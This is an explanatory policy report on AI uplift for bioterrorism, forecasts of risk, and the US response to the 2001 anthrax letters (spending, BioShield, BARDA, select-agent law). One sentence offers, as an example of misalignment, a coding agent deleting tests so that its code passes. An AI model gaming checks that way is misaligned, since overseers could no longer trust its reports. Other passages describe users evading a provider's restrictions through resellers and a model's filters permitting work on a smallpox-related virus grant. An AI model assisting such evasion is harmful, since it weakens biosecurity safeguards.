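# How the United States would probably respond to a first AI-assisted biological attack

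## What would count as a first AI-assisted biological attack, and how likely is one?

An AI-assisted biological attack is the deliberate release of a pathogen or toxin in which an artificial intelligence system materially helped the attacker. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that one has taken place. The anthrax letters of 2001, a biological attack carried out without AI, killed five people in the United States. An AI-assisted attack would bring a response from the same agencies and committees, and from the AI industry, which did not exist in 2001. Any prediction of what they would do has to be based on how they behaved on earlier occasions.

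### The event and its range

The definition covers events of very different sizes. At the small end, police arrest someone who has a toxin in the kitchen and a transcript of a chatbot's help on a phone, and nobody is hurt. An attack like the anthrax letters, with a handful of deaths and widespread fear, falls in the middle. At the large end, a contagious pathogen starts an epidemic. The gap between the middle and the large end is much greater than the gap between the small end and the middle, because a toxin harms only the people it reaches, while a contagious virus keeps spreading without the attacker. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) covers the small end, considering how chatbots could shorten the path from intent to a workable toxin plot.

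AI's part in the attack can vary just as much. An attacker might use a chatbot only incidentally, to tidy up a threatening letter or look up what any search engine would have given. AI help matters when it makes the attack faster, larger or more likely to work, for instance by fixing a procedure that the attacker would otherwise have spent months repeating. It is indispensable when the attack would have failed without it. Incidental use falls outside the definition, but chat logs would look much the same in news coverage whichever kind of use they recorded, and investigators would struggle to prove which kind had occurred.

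Uplift distinguishes AI help that mattered from incidental use. It is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available sources, such as the internet. A transcript of alarming answers does not establish uplift if the person could have easily found the same answers through a web search.

Such an attack would be a case of misuse, in which a person uses an AI system as a tool to do harm. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an example involving conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write guidance software for a rocket, then returned for help when a test firing apparently failed. Misalignment is a different problem, in which the AI system itself pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programming agent told to make some code pass its tests might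 delete the tests.

Where the model runs also matters. People can reach a hosted model, such as Claude, only through its provider, which can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them and close accounts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* explains that they can also modify them. Meta's Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, and Meta cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Both kinds are chatbots or the models underneath them. Biological AI tools are different, because their makers train them on biological data to design proteins or genomes. Most of the evidence on uplift and on actual plots concerns chatbots.

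### The record so far

Terrorists and violent extremists already use chatbots, mostly for conventional attacks. The most systematic count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague. Its paper *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, October 2026) reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI since the start of 2025. In one case, police allege that a Montreal teenager, arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, used AI in the planning.

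The count excludes cases in other countries. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that members of an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. Boko Haram, the jihadist group based in Nigeria, has used chatbots to improve its explosives and tactics, according to interviews with militants that ICCT attributes to a Cambridge University project. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes the researcher Juelich, who judges that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said that it had once considered mass-casualty weapons.

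There is no documented biological attack in which AI help mattered. AI help is harder to rule out in plots that never reached the point of release, because police withhold details, as they still did in the Montreal case when ICCT wrote about it. It would not be very surprising if a toxin plot had involved some chatbot use.

A California lawsuit shows how hard it can be to decide whether a small incident counts as an AI-assisted biological attack. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* describes a man's claim that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, and that she asked it about a poisonous plant. Prosecutors in North Carolina charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police. Even if every allegation were true, few people would call a domestic poisoning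 a biological attack. But a small first attack could easily involve the same combination of a plant toxin, a chatbot and a dispute about what the chatbot contributed.

The most serious biological cases on record involve scientists. Anthropic describes five such cases, all involving users who had bypassed its regional restrictions. In one, virologists with links to civilian and military institutions used a reseller to seek help with research meant to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, calls them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible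 efforts to build biological weapons*.

The evidence Anthropic published supports a narrower conclusion than Weber's, which is that trained people with laboratories want to use American models for research that could serve either medicine or weapons, and some will hide who they are to do so. Anthropic's filters kept the bird flu researcher on its weakest models, which the company estimates contributed mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. But a newer model, Claude Opus 5, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

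The public record therefore includes would-be killers using AI for bombs and other conventional attacks, and skilled biologists using AI for worrying research. It does not yet include a clear case of someone who combined the two.

### How much AI helps

The best direct evidence on uplift for beginners is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus used in gene therapy as the stand-in. All of them could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked for half, while the rest could use the leading large language models (the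 kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the DNA assembly task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents.

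The models may still have helped. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The results more or less rule out a dramatic effect on the average beginner in mid-2025, but a moderate effect remains possible.

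The tasks were easier than a real attack because the organizers supplied the premises and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and nobody had to join the steps into one continuous project. But the results may understate how much AI could help an attacker, because participants had only four hours of training in using it and worked with models from summer 2025, which developers have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. An attack also needs only one person to succeed, and an average over 77 volunteers is a poor guide to what the most capable and determined of them could do.

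For newer models, the public has to rely largely on what developers say about their own products. Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels at which they commit to stronger protections, and test each new model against them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a decision it called precautionary. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic says tests clearly put that generation of models well below the point where it could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research. It says it "cannot make that same assurance" about its current models, and it has put wider restrictions on biological questions in recent ones, especially Claude Fable 5.

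Anthropic's inability to rule out a capability does not show that its model has it, and the company adds that capability tests cannot prove that anyone would use it to build a weapon. The concern has also shifted toward people with more expertise. Safeguards on older models were aimed mostly at beginners who might recreate known weapons, but Anthropic now assesses the production of novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat. Even a well-run trial with undergraduates provides little evidence about that second threat.

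### What forecasters expect

No AI-assisted biological attack has ever happened, so its probability can only be estimated. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, according to the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The figure rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

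Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but the Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would put today's risk at 1.5% a year, or about 14% over a decade if the rate held steady. At 0.3% a year, the risk over a decade would be about 3%.

There is good reason to distrust that reading, because the experts were imagining what such a score would imply about the world, and the laboratory trial suggests that it implied less than they supposed. In a follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 specialists and proven forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median guess was that 27% of the people with AI would finish, five times the true figure. Virologists were less accurate than the generalists.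 After the respondents saw the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers by a different method, a simple model based on historical cases and expert judgment. If AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. All these forecasts are very uncertain, and their agreement is weaker support than it looks because forecasters read the same literature and often each other's work.

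In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% with two kinds of safeguard in place. The first would require developers to keep the most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaking, which means prompting a model in ways that get around its refusals. The second is mandatory synthesis screening, which would require companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA to check each order and customer for signs of danger. These are opinions about policies that nobody has tried at full strength, so the size of the drop deserves little weight. The experts' high expectations of measures already under discussion are more interesting, because governments in a hurry tend to turn to proposals that are ready.

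None of these figures is exactly the probability of a first AI-assisted attack. Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, and the thresholds exclude attacks as small as the anthrax letters. A small attack must be more likely than a catastrophic one because it is easier to carry out, and plotters are already using chatbots. The most likely first event is therefore a toxin case or a crude release with few victims and a dispute over how much the AI contributed. This is an inference, and the surveys don't estimate its probability.

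### Why the response is a question of its own

A small attack can still have large political effects. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that pushes an issue onto the agenda. Such an event may open a "policy window", a short period when a measure can pass because attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide. People who worry about more dangerous future AI systems use the term "warning shot" for a harmful event, short of the worst case, that could move people to act against the larger danger.

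Measures passed in such a window can last for decades. After the anthrax letters, Congress tightened controls on select agents (the listed pathogens and toxins whose possession and transfer the government regulates) and funded medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for biological and similar threats). Both policies are still in force 25 years later. An AI-assisted attack that injured a dozen people might be over within weeks, but the law that followed could still govern who may order DNA or download an AI model in the 2040s, however much AI systems have changed by then.

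## What did the anthrax letters do to biodefense spending?

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to several American news organizations and two senators. The first letters were postmarked 18 September, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, and a second batch was postmarked 9 October. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Congressional Research Service (2007) adds that thousands had to take preventive treatment. According to Roll Call's *Pharmaceuticals*, a 2011 account of the attack's legacy, the Senate's Hart office building closed for three months, and doctors prescribed an antibiotic to hundreds of congressional aides. Many of the people who voted on the response had therefore been close to the attack. Congress was approving money within months, years before investigators named a culprit.

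### How fast the money came

The US government's fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2002 began between the two mailings, and fiscal 2001 fairly represents spending before the attack. On 10 January 2002, three months after the second mailing, President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion appropriation to counter bioterrorism. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in three countries, reports that $1.1 billion of this was for preparedness, disease surveillance, links between laboratories and spare hospital capacity.

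The yearly figures below come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*. The civilian column excludes Department of Defense funding, which the Center includes in its totals. It includes research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines, has its own column because Congress set the money aside years before anyone could spend most of it.

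| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefense without BioShield ($ millions) | Project BioShield ($ millions) | NIH biodefense research ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 593 | 0 | 53 |
| 2002 | 3,924 | 0 | 198 |
| 2003 | 4,551 | 0 | 810 |
| 2004 | 5,075 | 885 | 1,821 |
| 2005 | 5,705 | 2,469 | 1,593 |

Civilian biodefense spending rose more than sixfold in the first year and nearly tenfold by fiscal 2005. Most of it went through the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose biodefense budget grew from $294 million in 2001 to $4.11 billion in 2005, according to the federal chart *HHS Biodefense Funding*. Including BioShield, the civilian total for the five years was about $23.2 billion. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) gives $24.4 billion for the same years, counting military programs that also protect civilians.

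Little of this money went toward responding to the anthrax letters themselves. The Postal Service received about $1.3 billion, and Sell and Watson list $20 million for cleaning up Capitol Hill. Nearly all the rest went toward preparing for possible future attacks.

Research money arrived later than money for hospitals and health departments but grew faster. NIH spending on biodefense research was 34 times as high in 2004 as in 2001, and HHS spent a further $743 million on research buildings in fiscal 2003 alone. Fauci (2002), in *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health*, described a request to raise the budget of his institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), by $1.5 billion in one year, to $4 billion. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of the institute's work, reports that by 2004 there were at least 60 new research initiatives,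 eight regional research centers, and funding to build two national and nine regional laboratories for work with dangerous pathogens.

In February 2005, 758 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that NIH grants for research on bacteria and yeast had dropped sharply since 2000 because biodefense was drawing the money away. Miller reports in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* that NIAID claimed the opposite. The institute's budget had grown, so biodefense cannot simply have displaced everything else, but grants for ordinary bacteriology could still have fallen, as the microbiologists complained.

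Very little of the new money went to preventing people from getting biological weapons. The Center puts prevention, which includes export controls and work with former Soviet weapons scientists, at under 2% of all spending against biological weapons between fiscal 2001 and 2008. Prevention budgets did rise, from $40 million in 2001 to $116 million in 2005, but the rest of the spending rose much faster. Large agencies were ready to spend on drugs, research and hospital preparedness, which probably explains much of the difference.

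Spending levelled off after 2005 and stayed high, although there was no further attack on the scale of the letters. Sell and Watson's civilian total, excluding BioShield, was between $5.4 billion and $6.1 billion in every year from 2006 to 2013. Spending may have stayed high partly because most of the programs had other uses, such as ordinary infectious disease research or hospital planning for other disasters, and a program with several purposes has more defenders when budgets are tight. Of the $78.8 billion in their tally for 2001 to 2014 (the 2014 figure is a budget request), only $13.9 billion was for programs concerned solely with biodefense. Funding for some of the earliest beneficiaries still fell. The 2014 budget proposed $658 million for state and local preparedness, 30% less than in fiscal 2002.

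No one can say precisely how much of this was due to the letters and how much to the attacks of 11 September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Responding to Biological Attacks* notes that bioterrorism funding was already increasing before either event. Kadlec (2013), who had been Bush's senior director for biodefense policy, recounts in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* that after the invasion of Afghanistan, American officials learned al-Qaeda had built a laboratory in Kandahar as part of an effort to make anthrax. The United States was already at war with a terrorist group, so it had good reason to see five deaths as the beginning of something worse. An equally small attack in a quieter year would probably bring in less money, so the 2001 figures are probably closer to a ceiling than to an average.

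### The stockpile, the sensors and the smallpox plan

In June 2002 Congress passed a broad bioterrorism law. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the law's funding at $4.6 billion, covering medicines and vaccines, food inspection, water system security and hospital preparedness. Agencies spent such money through their yearly budgets, so it should not be added to the figures in the table. The law also tightened controls on select agents.

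The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had run a national stockpile of medicines since 1999. The 2002 law required HHS to maintain what became the Strategic National Stockpile and to make sure it held enough smallpox vaccine for the country. Congress could therefore expand an existing program, which is usually quicker than designing a new one.

Vaccines expire, so a stockpile has to be replaced regularly. In *Project Bioshield* (2007), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that anthrax vaccine worth more than $12 million had already expired and estimated that losses could exceed $100 million a year. The armed forces used large amounts of the same vaccine and could have taken the older doses first, but the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had not settled how to transfer the money or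 who would be liable for side effects. HHS also planned to keep three expired lots for use in an emergency, which Food and Drug Administration rules prohibited.

BioWatch, a network of air sensors, followed in January 2003. The administration adapted many of the Environmental Protection Agency's 3,000 air-quality monitoring stations to detect releases of germs such as anthrax within 24 hours. Sell and Watson record BioWatch budgets of $78 million to $115 million a year from 2007 to 2013. *Anthrax revisited*, a 2023 review, lists BioWatch among the country's current defenses.

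The smallpox plan went much less well. The letters contained no smallpox, and the World Health Organization had declared the disease eradicated in 1980. But smallpox, unlike anthrax, spreads from person to person, and officials had been thinking about it before the letters. In Dark Winter, a 2001 government exercise, a simulated smallpox attack produced 300,000 cases in three weeks. Kadlec adds that intelligence at the time suggested that Iraq, Russia and North Korea held the virus for use as a weapon. In December 2002 the Bush administration announced that it would vaccinate about ten million health, emergency, law-enforcement and military personnel, then offer the vaccine to the public in 2004.

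Congress could pay for enough smallpox vaccine for everyone, but civilian vaccination was voluntary, and by the end of 2003 only about 40,000 civilian health workers had taken part. Health workers had reason to hesitate, because the disease no longer existed in nature and the vaccine was risky. Kadlec puts the risk of the vaccine then in use at one or two deaths and 15 to 50 life-threatening complications per million people vaccinated. At that rate, ten million vaccinations would have caused ten to twenty deaths, at least twice as many as the anthrax letters did.

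### How Project BioShield worked

By 2003 the government was funding plenty of early research on medical countermeasures, but few companies wanted to turn the results into products. *Project BioShield* (Gottron, 2011) reports that the drug industry attributed this to the lack of a commercial market. Anthrax almost never infects anyone in the United States, so the federal government would be the only serious customer for a better anthrax vaccine. A company could spend years developing one and then find that the government had lost interest.

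Bush proposed Project BioShield in his State of the Union address of January 2003 and signed the Project BioShield Act on 21 July 2004. An appropriation act for fiscal 2004 had already set aside $5.593 billion to last until the end of fiscal 2013, with $3.418 billion of it available in the first five years. Congress normally appropriates money one year at a time. By appropriating ten years' worth in advance, it was trying to assure companies that a later Congress would not leave them with unsold vaccine.

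Before any purchase, the Department of Homeland Security had to determine that a particular biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent posed a "material threat" to national security. HHS then decided whether the country needed a countermeasure against it and which product would be suitable. The two departments sent a joint recommendation to the White House. Once they had approval, HHS could sign a contract promising to buy a fixed quantity at a fixed price, up to eight years before it expected the product to be licensed. It paid when the company delivered. If the product failed to meet the requirements in time, HHS could cancel and owe nothing.

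A company's expected income from a product is the price the government would pay, multiplied by the chance that development succeeds and the chance that the government still wants to buy the product by then. BioShield made the purchase almost certain if development succeeded, but it didn't make success more likely. Because it paid only on delivery, the company also had to find the money for years of development. GAO, citing the FDA, puts the cost of developing a vaccine at $500 million to $1.2 billion and says it can take 15 years.

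The act also relaxed some procedures. HHS could authorize unapproved products in an emergency, a power it used during the 2009 influenza pandemic to allow antiviral drugs for very young children. NIAID could award small research grants through a faster review, and at first it did so within three to nine months. By 2009 the sense of emergency had apparently faded, and the four grants it made under the fast procedure took 18 to 20 months, longer than the usual 9 to 18.

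### The VaxGen contract

The first BioShield contract, worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, went to the Californian biotechnology company VaxGen on 4 November 2004. The existing vaccine worked but required six doses over 18 months, followed by yearly boosters, and NIAID wanted one that needed no more than three doses. VaxGen had never licensed a vaccine and had 120 employees at its peak.

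VaxGen was also a long way from having a product. NIAID was already paying it and a British firm, Avecia, to develop rival versions of the vaccine in case one failed. When HHS signed the purchase contract, VaxGen was at least a year from finishing its second round of human trials and was still working on tests of the vaccine's stability in storage. NIAID officials told GAO it had been too early to buy. Industry experts said a vaccine at that stage was usually five to eight years from completion and had about a 30% chance of success, but the contract called for the first 25 million doses within two years.

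According to GAO's interviews, an HHS official had put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, while a key VaxGen official said the company's own estimate was 10% to 15%. Multiplied by the contract price, VaxGen's estimate gives an expected income of roughly $90 million to $130 million, while the HHS official's gives roughly $700 million to $790 million. VaxGen signed anyway, counting on HHS to be flexible about the deadlines.

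HHS officials attributed the timing to a sense of urgency, saying they wanted to show the public that a better vaccine was coming. GAO countered that three years had passed since the letters and that realistic expectations could have tempered the urgency. The hurry weakened the development work on which the purchase depended. After the purchase contract was signed, NIAID cancelled some later stages of its own development contract to free funds for earlier stages that VaxGen was struggling to complete.

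The requirements also changed while the company was developing the vaccine. HHS wanted to be able to use it in an emergency before full licensing, but nobody knew in 2004 what evidence the FDA would require for that. The FDA issued draft guidance in June 2005 and final guidance in July 2007, after the contract had ended.

In May 2006, GAO's Keith Rhodes criticized payment on delivery before Congress, saying it placed the whole financial burden on the contractor, as Government Executive's *Continuing flaws in anthrax programs cited* (2006) reported. HHS extended the deadlines by two years that month. In November, the FDA halted the next human trial because VaxGen's data did not show that the vaccine was stable enough. The company missed the milestone for starting the trial, and HHS terminated the contract in December 2006.

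VaxGen had received about $1.5 million for security upgrades that the government required, and the remaining $877 million or so became available for other purchases. The design protected taxpayers by limiting the government's loss to less than 0.2% of the contract's value, but it failed to get the country a new anthrax vaccine. Five years after the letters, the country was still buying the old one. HHS spent $691 million of BioShield money on nearly 29 million doses of it between 2005 and 2007.

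### Why Congress created BARDA

Other small companies shared VaxGen's weakness. Large drug companies, which could have absorbed a failure, mostly stayed away from BioShield. The small ones that came forward often ran out of money between basic research and a finished product, a stretch the industry calls the "valley of death". A promise to buy a finished vaccine is of limited use to a firm that cannot afford the trials needed to finish it.

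In December 2006, the month the VaxGen contract ended, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act allowed HHS to pay up to half of a BioShield contract in stages, as a company reached agreed milestones. The act also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office within HHS that could fund the later stages of development directly and that took over running BioShield purchases. The government was now helping to pay for the work, and it could hope that more money and technical advice would also raise p in the earlier product.

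This moved risk from companies to taxpayers. Most products in development fail, and Gottron records the objection that BARDA would inevitably pay for some that nobody could use. Critics also thought companies were better judges than officials of how to develop a drug. Congress had in effect left those decisions to companies under the original BioShield, and had decided that this was not enough for this market.

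Starting in fiscal 2009, Congress paid for much of BARDA's work from BioShield's reserve. By January 2013, according to Kadlec, it had allowed the transfer of $1.823 billion, about a third of the original fund. Of that, $1.382 billion went to BARDA, and the rest to pandemic influenza and to basic research at NIH. There was a reasonable case for the transfers, because HHS had been committing only about $300 million a year, little more than half of what Congress had expected, and better-funded development might produce more things worth buying. But Congress had appropriated the money in advance to protect it from yearly budget politics, and companies complained that the transfers made it harder to raise capital.

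In 2010 the House also passed a bill that would have cancelled up to $2 billion of the balance to offset other spending, including disaster relief and summer jobs, but the final law left that out. Although the money was part of a ten-year commitment made after an attack, later Congresses could still redirect it.

### What the country had by 2013

By January 2013, HHS had signed 11 BioShield purchase contracts with seven companies, worth $2.686 billion. The contracts had added eight products to the stockpile, five of them licensed, for use against anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin and radiation. One was a safer smallpox vaccine for people who could not take the old one. HHS ordered 20 million doses of it in 2007, and the first delivery was complete by July 2010. Since 2004, BARDA and its predecessor had also supported 80 candidate products, and had ended 19 development contracts because of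 missed milestones or poor trial results. Such failures are common in drug development, where even the 50 largest companies succeed with only about one in six of the candidates they take into human trials.

These figures come from Kadlec, who thought they justified renewing the program and credited it with creating a new industry. The biotechnology industry's trade association paid for his study, and he had worked on biodefense in the White House that proposed BioShield, so his assessment needs to be compared with others.

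Those closest to the program were less enthusiastic. D.A. Henderson, whom the Bush administration brought in to help lead its biodefense effort in 2001, told Roll Call ten years later that the results were "a mixed bag". When a congressman asked Nicole Lurie, the HHS official in charge of preparedness, whether the country had stockpiled the countermeasures it needed, she answered, "Not completely." A 2010 HHS review found that developing new products was slower and more expensive than expected. GAO reported in 2011 that most of the needed countermeasures did not yet exist, and that anthrax was the only priority threat with a rapid diagnostic test. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, an academic study of governments' growing reliance on stockpiled drugs, still describes BioShield's success as a matter of considerable debate.

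In 2003 Bush asked for vaccines and treatments against agents such as anthrax, botulinum toxin, Ebola and plague. Ten years later BioShield had bought products for anthrax and botulinum toxin but none for Ebola or plague. The country was considerably better defended against a repeat of the 2001 attack, and somewhat better defended against a few others that officials had imagined. The stockpile offered much less protection against an attack with a different pathogen.

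Congress renewed BioShield in 2013 and authorized $2.8 billion over the next five years, the same yearly rate as before, but this time it left the actual appropriation for later. The president's first budget request under the new arrangement was $250 million, less than half that rate.

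## What did the anthrax letters do to the rules for laboratories?

Congress responded to the anthrax letters with new laws as well as new money. In October 2001 it created two crimes for possessing dangerous biological material. In June 2002 it required laboratories that held select agents to register, put their staff through background checks and admit inspectors. Congress passed both laws when the sender of the letters was still unknown. In 2008 the FBI named an Army scientist as the sender. He had continued to work with anthrax for years under the new rules.

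### The system before 2001

Until the mid-1990s, a private citizen in the United States could legally acquire plague bacteria. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to researchers. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts that Harris falsely claimed to run a laboratory and that the collection sent the vials. When he telephoned to complain that they hadn't arrived, his comments about his plans worried the staff, who alerted the CDC. Police later found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. Owning the bacteria broke no law, and Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud.

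By March 1996, a government committee that Morse co-chaired for the CDC had a plan to close the gap. Congress was already working on a counterterrorism bill after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and it added the plan to that bill, which became law in April. The Harris case had hurt nobody, so the plan probably passed this quickly because the bombing had already opened a policy window.

The 1996 law told HHS to list the pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, and the first list had 42 entries. From April 1997, any laboratory that shipped or received one of them had to register with the CDC. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to tell anyone. In the autumn of 2001, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, especially the Ames strain that investigators had found in the letters. The CDC could name only those that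 had transferred or received it since 1997, so its list was probably incomplete.

### What Congress added

According to *Responding to Bioterrorism*, a 2005 law review article, a GAO report noted in early September 2001 that the probability of a biological attack in the United States "has been considered to be low". President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October, 17 days after the second batch of anthrax letters was postmarked. Most of the act responded to the attacks of 11 September, but one section on biological weapons created two offenses.

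The first offense is unjustified possession. Anyone who knowingly has a biological agent or toxin can go to prison for up to ten years if its type or quantity is not reasonably justified by research, protection or another peaceful purpose. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the person meant to use it as a weapon. The offense excludes agents and toxins in their natural surroundings, so a rancher does not commit it by having a plague-infected rodent on the property.

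The second offense depends on who the person is. It forbids a "restricted person" to possess, ship or receive any select agent, whatever the reason. The act restricts eight groups:

- people under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- people with a conviction for such a crime
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- foreigners who are in the country illegally
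- people whom a court has found mentally incompetent, or who have spent time in a mental institution after a formal commitment
- nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents
- people with a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces

Most of these groups also appear in the federal law on who may not own a gun, which suggests that the drafters, working in a hurry, borrowed a list Congress had already accepted.

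The bioterrorism law of June 2002 regulated the possession and use of select agents as well as their transfer, closing the gap that the FBI had encountered. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) describes the system. A laboratory must register before it acquires a select agent. It must give the FBI the names of everyone who needs access, and the FBI checks them against criminal, immigration and national security databases. An approval lasts five years. The laboratory must also write plans for security, safety and emergencies, report any theft, loss or release, and allow unannounced inspections. The Department of Agriculture runs a nearly identical system for diseases of animals and plants. Fines can reach $250,000 per violation for a person and $500,000 for an institution, and criminal violations can bring up to five years in prison.

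The rules took effect in February 2003. About 200 institutions destroyed their stocks or gave them away instead of registering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*. By February 2009 there were 386 registered institutions, and 15,300 people had approval to handle select agents. Government inspectors found that 11 of the 15 universities they examined, and all eight state, local and private laboratories in a second sample, did not fully comply with the rules. In 2007 the CDC suspended research with select agents at Texas A&M University, reportedly because the university had let people without clearance handle the agents and had been slow to report that workers had been exposed.

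Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but no attack. Morse notes that it passed no new biosecurity law and relied instead on safety rules that dated back as far as 1900. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that the attack, more than general awareness of the danger, produced the American rules.

### A charge from 2001 in a 2026 case

Prosecutors still use the offenses that Congress wrote in those weeks. Phillips (2026), in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, reports that a federal grand jury indicted a 34-year-old East Cleveland man on two charges. One is possession of a biological toxin by a restricted person, a category that his conviction for a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge would put him in. The other falls under the part of the criminal code to which the PATRIOT Act added unjustified possession. WHIO-TV's *Ohio man with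 prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026) gives the maximum sentence as 15 years. The indictment does not establish that the charges are true.

A case described in News 5 Cleveland's *New details uncovered in deadly biological weapon case* suggests what the rules can and cannot do. Officers went to a man's apartment building on 19 September because a neighbor reported gunshots. After a standoff, they took him to a hospital. Police say he told an officer there that he was making ricin, a poison from castor beans, in his refrigerator. A later test was positive. Police have not described any plan to use it on anyone.

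If that account is right, the restricted-person rule let prosecutors charge him without proving a plot, but it did not help police find the toxin. He was on supervised release at the time, and police learned of the ricin only because he told them. Registration could not have helped either, because he never needed a laboratory or a supplier of microbes. The public accounts don't mention AI. But a small toxin case is the most likely form of a first AI-assisted attack, and prosecutors in such a case would already have the possession charges they needed, so legislators who wanted to respond would have to change something else.

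### What the rules cost researchers

The best-known attempt to measure how much the two laws hindered science is a 2010 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University. The team counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, leaving out reviews and other papers that the rules would not have affected, and compared the totals with American research funding. It did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent, as a comparison. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports the averages.

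| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not a select agent) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research funding per anthrax paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. Research on *Klebsiella*, which the rules did not cover, also became less productive, so some of the increase had other causes. Adjusted for that general decline, funding per paper rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

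Even the smaller figures probably overstate the rules' effect. Casman's team acknowledged that it could not match funding to particular papers. Morse, whose agency enforces the rules, objects that the study ignored the kind of research being done, and animal experiments in secure laboratories are expensive under any rules. NIH spending on biodefense research also rose sharply after the letters, and a budget can grow much faster than scientists can produce papers. Some of the money went into developing vaccines and drugs, which may lead to few publications. Funding for *Klebsiella* research had no comparable surge, so the comparison cannot correct for either effect.

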